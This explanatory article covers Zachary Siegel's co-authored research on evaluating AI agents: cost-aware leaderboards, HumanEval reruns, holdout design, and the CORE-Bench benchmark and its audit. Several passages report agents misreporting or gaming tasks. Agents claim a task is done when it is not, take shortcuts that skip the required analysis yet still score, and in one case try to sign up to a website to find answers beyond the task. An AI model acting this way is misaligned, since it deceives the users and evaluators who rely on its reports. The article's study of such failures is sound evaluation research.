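# Zachary Siegel on rigor, cost and reproducibility in evaluating AI agents

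## Who Zachary Siegel is and how AI agents are tested

Zachary S. Siegel is a doctoral student in computer science at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and a co-author of four papers on how to test AI agents. An AI agent is a language model set up to carry out a task over many steps using tools such as a command line or a web browser. The papers appeared between 2024 and 2026 and grew out of a group at Princeton University around the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. Siegel was a Princeton undergraduate when the work began. In all four papers, he and his co-authors object that people choose and praise agents based on a single score, which often hides what the agent cost to run and how it got its answers.

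His position in the author list varies across the four projects. He is first of five authors on *CORE-Bench* by Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), which tests whether agents can reproduce published results by rerunning the research code. In computer science the first author has usually led the work, so this is the project most nearly his own. He is third of five on *AI Agents That Matter* by Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024), a critique of the agent tests of the time, and fifth of 31 on *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* by Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), which ranks agents on cost as well as correct answers. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* by Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) revisits CORE-Bench after agents had come close to a perfect score on it. Siegel is thirteenth of its 14 authors, and by then the author list places him at MIT.

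Siegel graduated from Princeton in 2025 with a degree in computer science and a minor in philosophy. He later won a Hertz Fellowship, which pays for up to five years of doctoral study. MIT's announcement (2026) lists his field as the intersection of robotics, cognitive science and artificial intelligence, and his advisers as Leslie Kaelbling, Tomás Lozano-Pérez and Joshua Tenenbaum, so agent testing is no longer his main subject. In his senior thesis, *Computational Models of Goal Inference in Open-Ended Domains* (2025), he studied how people guess what someone else is trying to do from a few of their actions. His other papers, listed in ML Anthology's *Siegel, Zachary S*, deal with document search, the mathematics of training neural networks and learning robot actions from language.

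Siegel's views on agent testing appear only in papers he wrote with others, so the arguments are best credited to him and his co-authors together. His co-authors have done the public speaking. Narayanan was the guest on the TWIML AI podcast episode *AI Agents*, and Kapoor gave the 2025 conference talk *Building and evaluating AI Agents That Matter*. For an online workshop on agents in August 2024, Princeton Language and Intelligence (2024) listed Siegel among the Princeton hosts, not the invited speakers. The one statement in his own name is about human learning rather than agent testing. In Scarsdale10583's *Scarsdale Alum Zachary Siegel Awarded Hertz Fellowship*, a local news story from his home town, he said that recent AI research "has not focused on how humans learn in such remarkably general ways".

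### From prompt to score

For example, someone might give an agent a file with ten years of daily temperatures from a weather station and ask it to find the hottest day on record and write the date in a file named answer.txt.

A language model cannot do this alone, because it only takes in and produces text and cannot open a file. The scaffold is the software around the model that gives it tools, instructions and a loop to work in. It sends the model the instruction and a list of commands that the model may request. The model first requests the top of the file. The scaffold runs that command, adds the output to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back. The model then writes a short program that sorts the days by temperature, and the scaffold runs it. The top row is a day in March with a reading of 999 degrees. If the model treats 999 as the station's code for a broken thermometer,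 the program drops those rows and the second sort gives a day in July. The model then writes that date in answer.txt and reports that the job is finished. If the model does not treat 999 as a code, it writes the March date in the file and still reports that the job is finished.

An agent is a model plus its scaffold. Some recent papers call the scaffold a "harness", which is easy to confuse with what Anthropic's engineering guide calls an "evaluation harness", the infrastructure that hands out tasks and records results. People also disagree about what counts as an agent. The older textbook definition, anything that perceives its environment and acts on it, includes thermostats. In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor and colleagues treat the question as a matter of degree and don't offer a new definition. They consider a system more of an agent when its environment and goals are more complex,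 when it needs less supervision, and when the model itself decides more of what happens next. The weather task is low on that scale because its environment is one folder, though the model does choose each step.

A small program then scores the run by opening answer.txt and comparing the date in it with the correct one, which the task's author worked out beforehand. The agent gets one point or none, and its closing message does not count. Anthropic's guide likewise distinguishes the transcript, the full record of a run, from the outcome, the state of the world afterwards. For example, an agent may announce that it has booked a flight when the airline's database holds no reservation.

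A benchmark is a fixed set of such tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare agents. An agent that gets 36 of 50 tasks right has an accuracy of 72%.

That number is only useful if it carries over to weather files outside the benchmark, and the developer can accidentally make it misleading. Looking through the failures, she notices that 999 marks a broken thermometer, so she adds a line to the scaffold's instructions telling the agent to ignore readings of 999. Accuracy on the benchmark jumps, but the new line doesn't help with files from another weather service, which marks a broken thermometer with −99 or a blank. A holdout set guards against this by including only tasks that the benchmark's maker keeps from developers. Nobody can tune an agent to those tasks, so a large drop in accuracy between the public tasks and the holdout tasks is a sign of tuning. Benchmarks for agents badly need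 this protection because they are small, often a few hundred tasks. Siegel and his co-authors pointed out in 2024 that a lookup table of answers could in principle score 100% on many of them.

### Why one answer is easier to test than a whole run

To test a model on a multiple-choice question, an evaluator compares one reply with the correct answer. An agent's run has many steps, and any of them can go wrong. If a task takes thirty steps, each with a 98% chance of success, and no mistake can be undone, the agent finishes correctly 0.98³⁰ of the time, or about 55%. At 99% per step, the figure is 74%. Real agents notice and repair some of their mistakes, so this calculation underestimates their success rate, but they can also spend a very long time on repairs. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a test of coding agents, failing agents mostly kept going rather than giving up, and the median failed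 run contained 1.6 to 2.0 times as much model-written text as the median successful one.

The cost of running an agent grows faster than the length of the run. Model providers charge by the token, a chunk of text somewhat shorter than a word, and in the simplest scaffold every step sends the whole conversation again. If the first request is 2,000 tokens long and each step adds 1,000, ten steps send 65,000 tokens and twenty steps send 230,000. Doubling the steps therefore makes the input cost about three and a half times as much, before any discount for repeated text. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) confirms that input accounts for most of the cost of agentic coding. It also found that the cost is hard to predict. When the same agent worked on the same problem several times, the most expensive run generally cost about twice as much as the cheapest. In the expensive runs, the agent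 kept viewing and editing the same file.

Running an agent on a whole benchmark can be expensive. SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark built from real software bug reports, has over 2,000 tasks. The developers of SWE-Agent, an early agent for it, set a limit of $4 a task. Kapoor and colleagues calculated that one run through the benchmark could cost more than $8,000, and suspected that this was why so few agent results came with error bars.

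Error bars matter because two runs of the same agent differ. Models normally pick each token partly at random, and results still vary when that randomness is set to its minimum. One early difference, such as whether the model looks at ten rows of the weather file or a hundred, can change the rest of the run. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) ran six agents ten times each on SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of SWE-bench, and found that an agent's accuracy varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run. If a paper reports a rise from 31% to 33% based on one run each, the difference may be due to chance alone.

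Large gaps between agents do persist when a test is repeated. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), a test of how well agents can make programs run faster, compared eight agents over three rounds. The leader's scores varied widely (34.6%, 32.7% and 40.2%) even though nobody had changed the agent, but it came first every time, and only agents with similar scores changed places. A single run can therefore distinguish a strong agent from a weak one, but it cannot establish the order of two neighbours on a leaderboard, which is what most leaderboards are used for.

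The variation makes an agent less reliable for its users as well as harder to measure. An agent with a 90% chance of getting a task right on each independent attempt has only a 12% chance of getting it right twenty times in a row. Kundu (2026) explains in *The Agent Said It Was Done. The Database Disagreed* that Microsoft's ThinkingBox benchmark requires twenty successes in a row and grades the records the agent leaves behind.

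### How much of the score belongs to the scaffold

An agent's benchmark score depends on both the model and the scaffold, although headlines tend to attribute it to the model. Changing the scaffold can change the score a lot. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench, under a standard scaffold and 55.4% under Claude Code, the coding tool from the model's own developer. On a corrected version of CORE-Bench, Nadgir and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 scored 94.9% in OpenAI's Codex tool and 51.3% in the scaffold that Siegel and his co-authors had written in 2024. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 100% in that older scaffold, so a bad scaffold alone doesn't explain GPT-5.4's lower score.

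Such cases are striking partly because they were picked for being so. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) points out that most published comparisons of scaffolds rest on single runs, so a reader cannot tell whether changing the scaffold moved the score more than rerunning the same agent would have. The paper did find real effects on accuracy, but in particular pairings of model and scaffold, and a scaffold that helped one model could hurt another. Some gaps come from how the scaffold is connected to the benchmark. In one study that the paper cites, a scaffold's score rose from 19.1% to 73.4% when the testers replaced a minimal connection with a full one.

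The scaffold's average effect on accuracy may now be small, at least for strong models that write code. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* ran three models in three scaffolds on 642 tasks. The task explained 32% of the variation between success and failure, the model 2.7%, and the scaffold 0.3%. The scaffold did affect cost, with Kimi K3 using 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one scaffold and 2.6 million in another. *Beyond the Model* (2026) also found a smaller effect on accuracy for a newer model. Compared with a bare-bones scaffold on SWE-bench Verified, the more elaborate OpenHands added 13.6 points to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score but only 5.5 to that of its successor, Claude 4 Sonnet. The benefit did not decline smoothly in every model family, and the paper suggests that very weak models cannot make use of an elaborate scaffold.

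Testers still have to report the scaffold, because a bad match between model and scaffold can sharply lower a score, and nobody knows beforehand which matches are bad. If scaffolds now differ more in cost than in how many tasks they solve, a ranking by accuracy alone will miss most of the difference.

### Ranking on two scales at once

Siegel and his co-authors wanted cost and accuracy side by side, and the usual tool for that is the Pareto frontier, which takes its name from the economist Vilfredo Pareto. Take three invented agents and a hundred weather tasks:

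| Agent | Accuracy | Cost of 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | $10 |
| B | 75% | $50 |
| C | 70% | $80 |

Agent B gets more tasks right than agent C and costs less, so nobody who cares only about accuracy and cost should choose C. Agent A is cheaper than B but less accurate, so neither is clearly the better choice. An agent is on the Pareto frontier, as A and B are, if no other agent is at least as accurate and at least as cheap, and better on one of the two. A ranking by accuracy alone would put C second, above A.

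The frontier narrows the choice, but the final decision depends on how much a right answer is worth. B costs $40 more than A and gets 15 more answers right, or about $2.67 for each extra right answer. That is worth paying if a wrong date would end up in a flood-defence plan, but not if the answer is only needed to settle a bet.

*AI Agents That Matter* also requires the frontier to be convex. Kapoor and colleagues draw straight lines between the best agents and exclude any agent that falls below a line. Suppose a fourth agent, D, gets 62% right for $40. By the definition above, D would be on the frontier because it is more accurate than A and cheaper than B. But a user could toss a coin for each task and send it to A on heads and to B on tails. On average, that mixture gets 67.5% right for $30, making it more accurate and cheaper than D, so D falls below the line between A and B and is off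 the frontier.

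## The 2024 paper "AI Agents That Matter"

In early 2024 nobody could have drawn such a frontier from the papers that introduced the best-known coding agents, because they reported accuracy and none gave cost as a headline figure. Kapoor and colleagues argued in July 2024 that this made progress look greater than it was. A developer could raise accuracy by spending more or by fitting an agent to a benchmark's particular tasks, and careless scoring had also inflated some published results. In *New paper* (2024), the blog post announcing the work, they wrote that research was itself "contributing to hype and overoptimism".

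Spending more on model calls raises accuracy because a language model's answers vary, so each extra call is another chance to be right. AlphaCode, a system for programming contests, used the same model throughout and solved close to 0% of its problems with one try, over 15% with 1,000 tries and over 30% with a million. A problem counted as solved if any of the system's ten best answers was correct. A leaderboard that shows only accuracy can therefore rank an agent first because it had the largest budget.

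The paper came out as a preprint in July 2024 and in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in May 2025. The main experiments are the same in both versions, but the journal version surveys nearly twice as many benchmarks and softens one claim. All the scores date from spring 2024 and come from models that newer ones have long since surpassed, so they don't show what agents can do today.

### Simple retries on HumanEval

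HumanEval is a set of 164 short programming problems. Each describes a function to write, usually with a few example tests, and the answer must pass a separate set of tests to count as correct. Kapoor, Stroebl and Narayanan (2024) first published the cost comparison in an April blog post, *AI leaderboards are no longer useful*, which Siegel did not co-author. The comparison then became the opening experiment of the five-author paper.

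Siegel and his coauthors reran three published agents. All three run the model's program on the example tests, but they respond differently if it fails. LDB steps through the failing program to find the error. LATS explores several alternative solutions. Reflexion prompts the model to write down what went wrong before it tries again.

"AI Agents That Matter" compares these with three much simpler methods. "Retry" sends the problem to the same model up to five times, stopping when a program passes the example tests. "Warming" does the same but raises the temperature, the setting that controls how random the output is, from 0 on the first try to 0.3 and finally 0.5. "Escalation" starts with a cheap model, Llama-3 8B, and moves to a costlier one after each failure, ending with GPT-4. In all three, the first program to pass the example tests is the final answer, even if it later fails the scoring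 tests.

Kapoor and colleagues ran every system five times. The table gives the average accuracy and the average cost of all 164 problems.

| System | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, single call | 73.9% | $0.05 |
| Escalation | 85.0% | $0.27 |
| LDB (GPT-3.5) | 80.2% | $0.63 |
| GPT-4, single call | 89.6% | $1.93 |
| LDB (GPT-4 writes, GPT-3.5 debugs) | 91.0% | $2.19 |
| Warming (GPT-4) | 93.2% | $2.45 |
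| Retry (GPT-4) | 92.0% | $2.51 |
| Reflexion (GPT-4) | 87.8% | $3.90 |
| LDB (Reflexion writes, GPT-3.5 debugs) | 88.9% | $4.19 |
| LDB (GPT-4) | 93.3% | $6.36 |
| LDB (Reflexion writes, GPT-4 debugs) | 92.9% | $7.26 |
| LATS (GPT-3.5) | 80.4% | $9.49 |
| LATS (GPT-4) | 88.0% | $134.50 |

LDB with GPT-4 scored highest, a tenth of a point above warming, but cost 2.6 times as much. The scores of both systems varied by more than a tenth of a point between repeated runs. LATS with GPT-4 cost 55 times as much as warming and scored lower than a single call to GPT-4.

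"AI Agents That Matter" states that Reflexion and LDB cost over 50% more than warming, but this is not true of every version. LDB with GPT-3.5 as the debugger was slightly cheaper than warming, though 2.2 points less accurate. It is still below the frontier, because a user could get about 92.2% accuracy for the same $2.19 by mixing escalation and warming.

Kapoor and colleagues repeated the experiment with the June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, because the newest models might have seen HumanEval's problems during training, which would inflate the score of a plain call to the model. Warming scored 90.6% for $3.88, LDB with GPT-4 scored 91.2% for $9.31, and LATS with GPT-4 scored 83.5% for $360.02.

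### What had caused the gains

Elaborate agents lost their advantage on HumanEval when Kapoor and colleagues compared them with a method that gets extra tries at a problem but does no reflecting. They knew of no agent paper that had made this comparison on the benchmark. Many people in the field believed that planning, reflection and debugging had raised scores. The paper calls these "System 2" methods, after the psychologists' term for slow, deliberate thought. But an agent that reflects on a failed program also gets another try at the problem, so the right comparison is with a method that gets the extra tries too. Comparing the agent with a single model call cannot separate the effect of reflection from that of the extra tries.

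Most of the apparent benefit of debugging in LDB came from a baseline that was too low. Its developers reported 75.0% for GPT-4 alone and 89.6% when GPT-3.5 debugged GPT-4's programs, a gain of 14.6 points. In the reruns, GPT-4 alone scored 89.6% and the combination scored 91.0%, a gain of 1.4 points.

The methods may still be useful, since GPT-4 already solved nine problems in ten on a single call, which left little room for any technique to help. The preprint described a "lack of evidence" that System 2 methods were responsible for the gains, and the journal version changed this to a "lack of clarity". The journal version also added a counterexample, OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. It outperformed the older GPT-4o even when GPT-4o could retry and reflect, and after accounting for the computing each used. Both versions say that System 2 methods may help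 on harder tasks such as those in SWE-bench. The abstract still says that the community had reached "mistaken conclusions about the sources of accuracy gains", which is more than the experiment can support.

Retrying also requires a way to recognise a right answer. HumanEval supplies example tests, but a request to summarise a contract comes with none. The comparison is still fair, because LDB, LATS and Reflexion depend on the same tests, but the cheap methods won't work for every task. Where there is no test, a developer can ask several times and take the most common answer, which helps on mathematics and multiple-choice questions but is hard to apply to an essay. Weak tests can also miss errors. Escalation scored lower than a single call to GPT-4 because some wrong programs from the cheaper models passed the example tests, so those problems were never sent to GPT-4.

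Expensive runs can be informative. Someone who wants to know whether a model can break into a computer network should not stop at two dollars, and AlphaCode's million tries found correct programs that one try would have missed. "AI Agents That Matter" leaves room for such runs, since it proposes reporting what a score cost and sets no limit on spending. Its impact statement even recommends cost figures for safety tests, because they show evaluators how affordable a dangerous capability is. But the paper also calls retrying "scientifically meaningless", which is wrong for judging what a model can do, because it is useful to know how fast success rises with the number of tries.

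### Designing for cost as well as accuracy

Once an evaluation includes cost, developers can try to lower it. Kapoor and colleagues did this on HotPotQA, a set of questions that each require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. They started with DSPy, a tool that automatically adds worked examples to an agent's instructions to improve them. The examples tend to raise accuracy, but the agent sends them to the model with every question, so the user pays for them each time.

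The paper therefore separates the fixed cost *F*, which the developer pays once to tune the agent, from the variable cost *v* of answering each question. Answering *n* questions costs *F* + *vn*. Spending more on tuning makes sense if it lowers *v* and *n* is large.

DSPy's own methods search for examples that make the agent more accurate. The joint optimization searches for both high accuracy and short instructions. It varies the temperature, the number and choice of examples, and whether to include formatting instructions. The team tuned each agent on 100 questions and tested it on 200 others, counting a question as correct if the agent found all the Wikipedia articles needed to answer it.

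| Model and design | Accuracy | Variable cost per 100 questions | Fixed cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, untuned | 43.6% | $0.095 | none |
| GPT-3.5, DSPy few-shot | 47.0% | $0.384 | $0.029 |
| GPT-3.5, DSPy random search | 49.5% | $0.376 | $2.696 |
| GPT-3.5, joint optimization | 50.9% | $0.174 | $2.714 |
| Llama-3-70B, untuned | 44.8% | $0.194 | none |
| Llama-3-70B, DSPy few-shot | 62.2% | $0.661 | $0.028 |
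| Llama-3-70B, DSPy random search | 61.7% | $0.643 | $4.820 |
| Llama-3-70B, joint optimization | 60.1% | $0.374 | $3.844 |

The paper reports that joint optimization cut variable cost by 53% for GPT-3.5 and 41% for Llama-3-70B at similar accuracy. Few-shot DSPy costs almost nothing to tune. Joint optimization costs $2.685 more for the GPT-3.5 agent but saves $0.0021 a question, so it recovers the extra cost after about 1,280 questions. The Llama agent takes about 1,330 questions, and a busy product would handle either number quickly.

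DSPy sends up to eight examples with each question by default and does not optimize for cost, so lowering that number by hand might have achieved part of the saving. "Similar accuracy" is also a loose description for Llama, which scored 2.1 points lower than the few-shot version, a difference of about four questions in 200. A test of this size can't show whether that difference is chance or a real loss. The journal version adds that the optimized Llama agent matched GPT-4 at less than half the cost, and that none of the designs made GPT-3.5 perform as well as Llama.

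### Why buyers need different tests from researchers

A researcher testing whether a new training method works has good reason to ignore prices, because they change from month to month and a large company can offer lower ones than a small laboratory. The paper calls this kind of testing model evaluation and accepts measures such as the computing used in training. A company choosing a model for its product is doing what the paper calls downstream evaluation, and it also needs to know the price.

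Substitutes for price can mislead a buyer. When the French company Mistral advertised a new model in 2024, it compared models by "active parameters", the parameters a model uses to process each token. By that measure, its older Mixtral 8x7B cost about as much to run as Llama 2 13B, but one hosting company was charging twice as much for Mixtral.

NovelQA, a benchmark of about 2,300 questions on 88 novels, can mislead a buyer even when the dollar figures are right. Kapoor and colleagues tested GPT-4 on its multiple-choice questions in two ways, giving the model either the entire novel or only ten short passages that a search program picked as seemingly relevant, a method called retrieval. Accuracy was nearly identical, at 67.81% with the entire novel and 67.89% with retrieval, although the team could afford only one run of each. The whole benchmark cost $99.80 with entire novels and $52.80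 with retrieval, so retrieval looked about half as expensive.

But in NovelQA the model gets all the questions about a novel at once, so it processes the text only once for an average of 26 questions. Readers usually ask one question at a time. A single question about a new novel cost $1.115 with the entire text and $0.051 with retrieval, a ratio of about 22. NovelQA suits researchers studying how well models handle long texts, but a company using it to plan a chatbot for readers would get the cost comparison wrong by a factor of ten.

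Prices go out of date quickly, so "AI Agents That Matter" publishes input and output token counts along with dollar costs. Anyone can then recalculate the costs at current prices, and the team built a web page that does this for the HumanEval agents. If two agents use the same model in a similar way, a price cut lowers both costs and leaves their ratio roughly unchanged. Escalation's relative cost is more likely to change because it uses four models whose prices can move separately. Token counts cannot show how an agent would perform with a cheaper model released later, so someone would have to run the test again to find out.

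### What to keep back from developers

Siegel and his co-authors also argued that an ordinary holdout set is often too easy. If the hidden tasks closely resemble the public ones, an agent can pass both and still fail at the job the benchmark is supposed to represent. The broader the ability being tested, the more the hidden tasks should differ from the public ones. The paper distinguishes four levels, and the last two columns count the benchmarks that met its standard in each version.

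| What the benchmark is meant to cover | What to hold out | Preprint | Journal |
|---|---|---|---|
| One task under fixed conditions, such as school mathematics problems | More problems of the same kind | 1 of 1 | 1 of 2 |
| One task under changing conditions, such as booking flights on sites that get redesigned | Examples from changed conditions | 3 of 6 | 4 of 10 |
| Any task in one field, such as using the web | Whole tasks | 1 of 8 | 3 of 18 |
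| Tasks in any field | Whole fields | 0 of 2 | 0 of 3 |

The count was generous, because a benchmark passed even if its makers had only said they intended to add a suitable holdout. Only 5 of 17 benchmarks passed in the preprint and 8 of 33 in the journal version, while the number with no holdout and no plan for one rose from 7 to 17. The team often had to guess what a benchmark was meant to cover, so individual entries are open to dispute. Siegel's own CORE-Bench did not pass in the journal version, because its hidden papers came from the same scientific disciplines as its public ones.

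The paper's main example is WebArena, which asks agents to carry out 812 tasks on copies of sites such as Reddit and GitLab. An agent called STeP led the leaderboard with 35.8%, more than ten points ahead of the next agent. STeP's developers had written rules for these specific sites. For example, to open a user's profile on the Reddit copy, STeP added "/user/" and the person's name to the web address. This rule would fail if the site changed its addresses, but WebArena's sites never changed. The benchmark also had no hidden sites, where the rules would have been useless.

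STeP's developers wanted to build reliable routines for tasks known in advance, and site-specific rules are a sensible way to do that. Kapoor and colleagues did not accuse them of cheating. But a company would be wrong to expect the same 35.8% success rate on websites in general. "AI Agents That Matter" holds benchmark makers responsible for preventing such shortcuts, because closing off a shortcut once is easier than checking every agent for it.

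Agent tests can also understate how useful agents are. Most tests have the agent work alone, but people who use agents correct them along the way. The paper cites a study in which simple human feedback raised GPT-4's score on a set of hard programming problems from 0% to over 86%. The criticism that progress is overstated therefore applies to scores for unaided work, and an agent that scores poorly may still be useful to someone who supervises it.

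### Results that did not reproduce

Kapoor and colleagues compared six published agent scores on HumanEval with the averages from the reruns, and five of the published scores were higher. LATS with GPT-4 fell from 94.4% to 88.0%, Reflexion from 91.0% to 87.8%, and LDB working on Reflexion's programs from 95.1% to 88.9%. The exception was LDB using GPT-4 to write programs and GPT-3.5 to debug them, which rose from 89.6% to 91.0%.

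Some of the trouble began with HumanEval, whose makers designed it for models that answer once. Three of its problems lack the example tests that all three agents need. The developers of Reflexion and LATS left those problems out, while LDB's developers wrote tests for them. The leaderboard site Papers With Code then ranked results from these different versions together. LATS's developers also checked some answers against only part of the scoring tests, which raised the agent's score by about three points. LDB's developers believed that GPT-3.5 had written the programs they took from Reflexion, but GPT-4 had written them.

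The order of the tasks affected results on WebArena. Its copy of Reddit limits how often a user can post, so an agent that does several posting tasks in a row gets blocked. This affected 30 of the 129 Reddit tasks in STeP's evaluation. In one of them, STeP had to ask where new drivers in Pittsburgh could practise. It filled in the form, got an error message and correctly concluded that it could not post, but the scoring program recorded a success. The limit could therefore lower a score by blocking the agent, or leave it too high if the scoring program missed the failure.

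The paper traces such errors to missing standards. Benchmark makers supplied scoring programs that did not suit every agent, so developers wrote their own and introduced bugs. Repeat runs were also expensive, so lucky scores went unchecked. The sample covers only two benchmarks and five papers, and it leans towards agents near the top of a leaderboard, where lucky scores are most likely to appear. It is good evidence that the leading results of the time were too high, but weaker evidence about agent research as a whole.

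### How people responded

The developers whose work the paper criticised were cooperative. LATS's developers explained that they had dropped a fourth problem because of an execution error, and agreed to correct their manuscript. LDB's developers acknowledged the mix-up over GPT-3.5 and also planned a correction. On the project's website, Kapoor and colleagues thank members of the Reflexion, STeP, NovelQA, LDB and LATS teams for comments on a draft. The replies the paper reports address particular errors, not the larger complaint that the agents cost too much for what they added.

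According to the July 2024 post *New paper*, cost-accuracy charts had become "increasingly common" in the two months since the April post. The July post gives no count, and its writers had an interest in the claim being true. They expected practices to improve quickly, partly because agent researchers usually share their code and products built on misleading tests fail in public. Kapoor and colleagues later built the Holistic Agent Leaderboard to put the recommendations into practice.

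*Identical Runs, Different Results*, a 2026 study of coding agents, cites "AI Agents That Matter" for the principle that testers should evaluate cost and accuracy together. It also describes HarnessTax, another 2026 study, in which the scaffold again affected cost far more than success. The best pairing of model and scaffold in HarnessTax succeeded in 97.8% of its attempts on a sample of tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of SWE-bench.

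## CORE-Bench, a test of whether agents can reproduce published research

In September 2024, two months after "AI Agents That Matter", Siegel and his co-authors released CORE-Bench, a benchmark that tests computational reproducibility, which means getting a paper's reported results again by running its code on its data. This takes less work than replication, where researchers repeat the study itself, perhaps with new human subjects, but it still often fails. Siegel and colleagues cite a 2022 challenge in which volunteers had the code and data for 28 machine-learning papers and could not fully reproduce 10 of them. Common causes are unrecorded software library versions and old libraries that don't work on new machines.

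Scientists could also use agents that do this task to check their own code before publishing it, and journals could use them to check submissions. The launch post, *Can AI automate computational reproducibility?* (2024), predicted that agents which improved on the benchmark would become "actually useful to scientists".

### What the agent has to do

Checking a paper from scratch can take hours, so Siegel and colleagues started from Code Ocean, a website where researchers publish "capsules" that bundle code, data and a working software environment. From 5,090 capsules they chose 90 papers: 37 in computer science, 28 in social science and 25 in medicine. The code had to be in Python or R, finish within 45 minutes and give nearly the same results every time. They wrote 181 questions about the output, such as a neural network's accuracy at a certain point in training or the label on a chart's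 axis. An agent gets a task right only if it answers all of that paper's questions correctly, and every task has at least one question that is hard to guess.

Each paper appears at three levels of difficulty, which makes 270 tasks. On the easy level the agent receives the output of a finished run and only has to find the answers. On the medium level it has to run the code, but it gets a Dockerfile, which automates rebuilding the software environment. On the hard level it gets the code, the data and a README file. It has to work out which libraries the code needs, install them, find the right script, run it, and read the answers from text or charts. Developers could practise on 45 of the papers, and the published scores come from the other 45.

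The launch scores below come from models that are long out of date. CORE-Agent's scores are averages of three runs, and AutoGPT's are from a single run.

| Agent | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Agent, GPT-4o | 60.0% | 57.8% | 21.5% |
| CORE-Agent, GPT-4o-mini | 44.4% | 32.6% | 16.3% |
| AutoGPT, GPT-4o | 35.6% | 37.8% | 6.7% |
| AutoGPT, GPT-4o-mini | 8.9% | 2.2% | 2.2% |

Siegel and colleagues spent a few days turning AutoGPT, a popular general-purpose agent, into CORE-Agent. They added a check that the answer file was complete and gave the agent hints, such as to work out which libraries it needed before running anything. With GPT-4o, these changes more than tripled the agent's score on the hard level.

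The team capped spending at $4 per task. Raising the cap to $10 on the practice papers only increased GPT-4o's score from 26% to 31%. Agents mostly got stuck installing software, often trying the same library repeatedly. One tried to open an account on Code Ocean to look up what was missing, but couldn't because the site needs JavaScript. The team blocked the site in the released version of the test.

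### A grading rule that was too loose and too strict

Some programs use random numbers, so a correct run can give a slightly different answer each time. Siegel and colleagues therefore ran every paper's code three times by hand and accepted any numerical answer in the range

mean ± *t* · *s* · √(1 + 1/*n*)

where *s* is the standard deviation of the manual runs, *n* is their number, and *t* comes from a standard statistical table. This is a 95% prediction interval, a range that should contain the next run 95% of the time. For three runs, *t* is 4.30.

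Suppose the manual runs gave 0.80, 0.82 and 0.84. The mean is 0.82 and *s* is 0.02, so the margin is about 0.10 and the rule accepts any answer from about 0.72 to 0.92. The range is wide because three runs don't predict a fourth precisely. An agent that made a mistake and got 0.75 would pass.

If all three runs gave 0.8234567, *s* is zero and the rule accepts only that number. An agent that reports 0.823 fails, and so does one whose computer rounds the last digit differently. Only 17 of the 181 questions had answers that varied between runs, so the rule usually required an exact match. This did little harm in 2024, when few agents got far enough to produce a correct number.

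### Declared solved in December 2025

By November 2025 the best score on the hard level was 51%. Then Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher, ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code instead of CORE-Agent, and it scored 78% under automatic grading. He also found mistakes in the grading. On 3 December, after three days of checking, Kapoor announced in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* that the corrected score was 95%.

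The count in the announcement is slightly puzzling. The *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard gives scores of 77.78% and 95.5%, or 35 of 45 tasks and 42 of 44. Kapoor wrote that the team changed eight marks to correct and removed one task whose data was no longer online. If the agent failed the removed task, as it presumably did, only seven marks can have changed. Eight is possible only if the grader had originally marked that task correct, even though nobody could do it. Either way, the agent failed two of the remaining 44 tasks, so the discrepancy doesn't affect the conclusion.

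A more serious weakness is that the correction could only raise the score. Carlini and the team looked for right answers that the grader had marked wrong, but the announcement doesn't mention a search for undeserved passes.

### Errors that lowered scores and shortcuts that raised them

Nadgir and colleagues made that search in their June 2026 audit of the benchmark's construct validity, meaning whether a score measures the ability it is said to measure. They used log analysis, reading the record of an agent's actions to see how it reached its answer. A program called Docent used language models to flag suspicious steps, and people checked what it flagged. The audit found errors in 15 of the 45 hard tasks and shortcuts in 20; four tasks had both.

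| Fault | Tasks | Example | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grading too strict | 7 | The agent gives an unrounded figure from a text file, but the grader expects the rounded one from a chart | Too low |
| Task impossible | 4 | The data's web address no longer works | Too low |
| Question unclear or wrong | 3 | The question asks for accuracy on a test dataset without saying which one | Too low |
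| Wrong answer key | 1 | The question asks for the highest value on an axis, but the key has the lowest | Too low |
| Shortcut | 20 | The agent counts rows in a file that came with the code and never runs the analysis | Too high |

Thirty-one of the 45 tasks had at least one fault. Nobody has calculated the net effect on past scores. An agent could have used the 20 shortcuts to skip the work and earned the same mark as an agent that did it properly.

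Some faults were hard to foresee. One question asked which line on a chart was highest at a certain point, and the three manual runs agreed on the answer. Several agents later failed the task without any visible mistake, so the team ran the code twice more and found that the answer changed from run to run.

Nadgir and colleagues removed 16 tasks, repaired 15 and added 10 to produce a corrected version, CORE-Bench v1.1, with 39 tasks. They also loosened the grading to allow for rounding. Scores stayed high, with the best agent getting all 39 tasks right and several others missing only one, for 97.4%. Claude Code with Opus 4.5, the agent behind the December announcement, scored 89.7%.

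The corrected benchmark is therefore still saturated, meaning that the best agents score so close to the ceiling that accuracy no longer separates them. The audit tests this by comparing the gap between the first- and fifth-ranked agents with the gap that chance could produce. Its cautious formula treats the 39 tasks as if they were about six, which puts the threshold at 12.4 points, while the actual gap was 2.6 points. Counting all 39 tasks in full lowers the threshold to about 5 points, which is still larger than the actual gap.

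High scores could also mean that developers had tuned their agents to these kinds of papers. To check, the team tested 12 agents, all using OpenAI's Codex tool, on 19 other tasks: ten in engineering, five in physics, two in economics and two in computer science. Scores ranged from 84.2% to 100%, a difference of three tasks. This is decent evidence that the skill carries over to other fields, but the new tasks had the same format as the old ones. The team had also dropped five tasks after reading logs of Codex runs that failed them. It was right to remove faulty tasks, but looking for faults only among failures tends to raise scores, as it did in December.

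### Reproducing papers outside the benchmark

Kapoor acknowledged in the announcement that real papers may be harder to reproduce. CORE-Bench leaves out code that takes more than 45 minutes to run, and agents have to reproduce only a few results from each paper.

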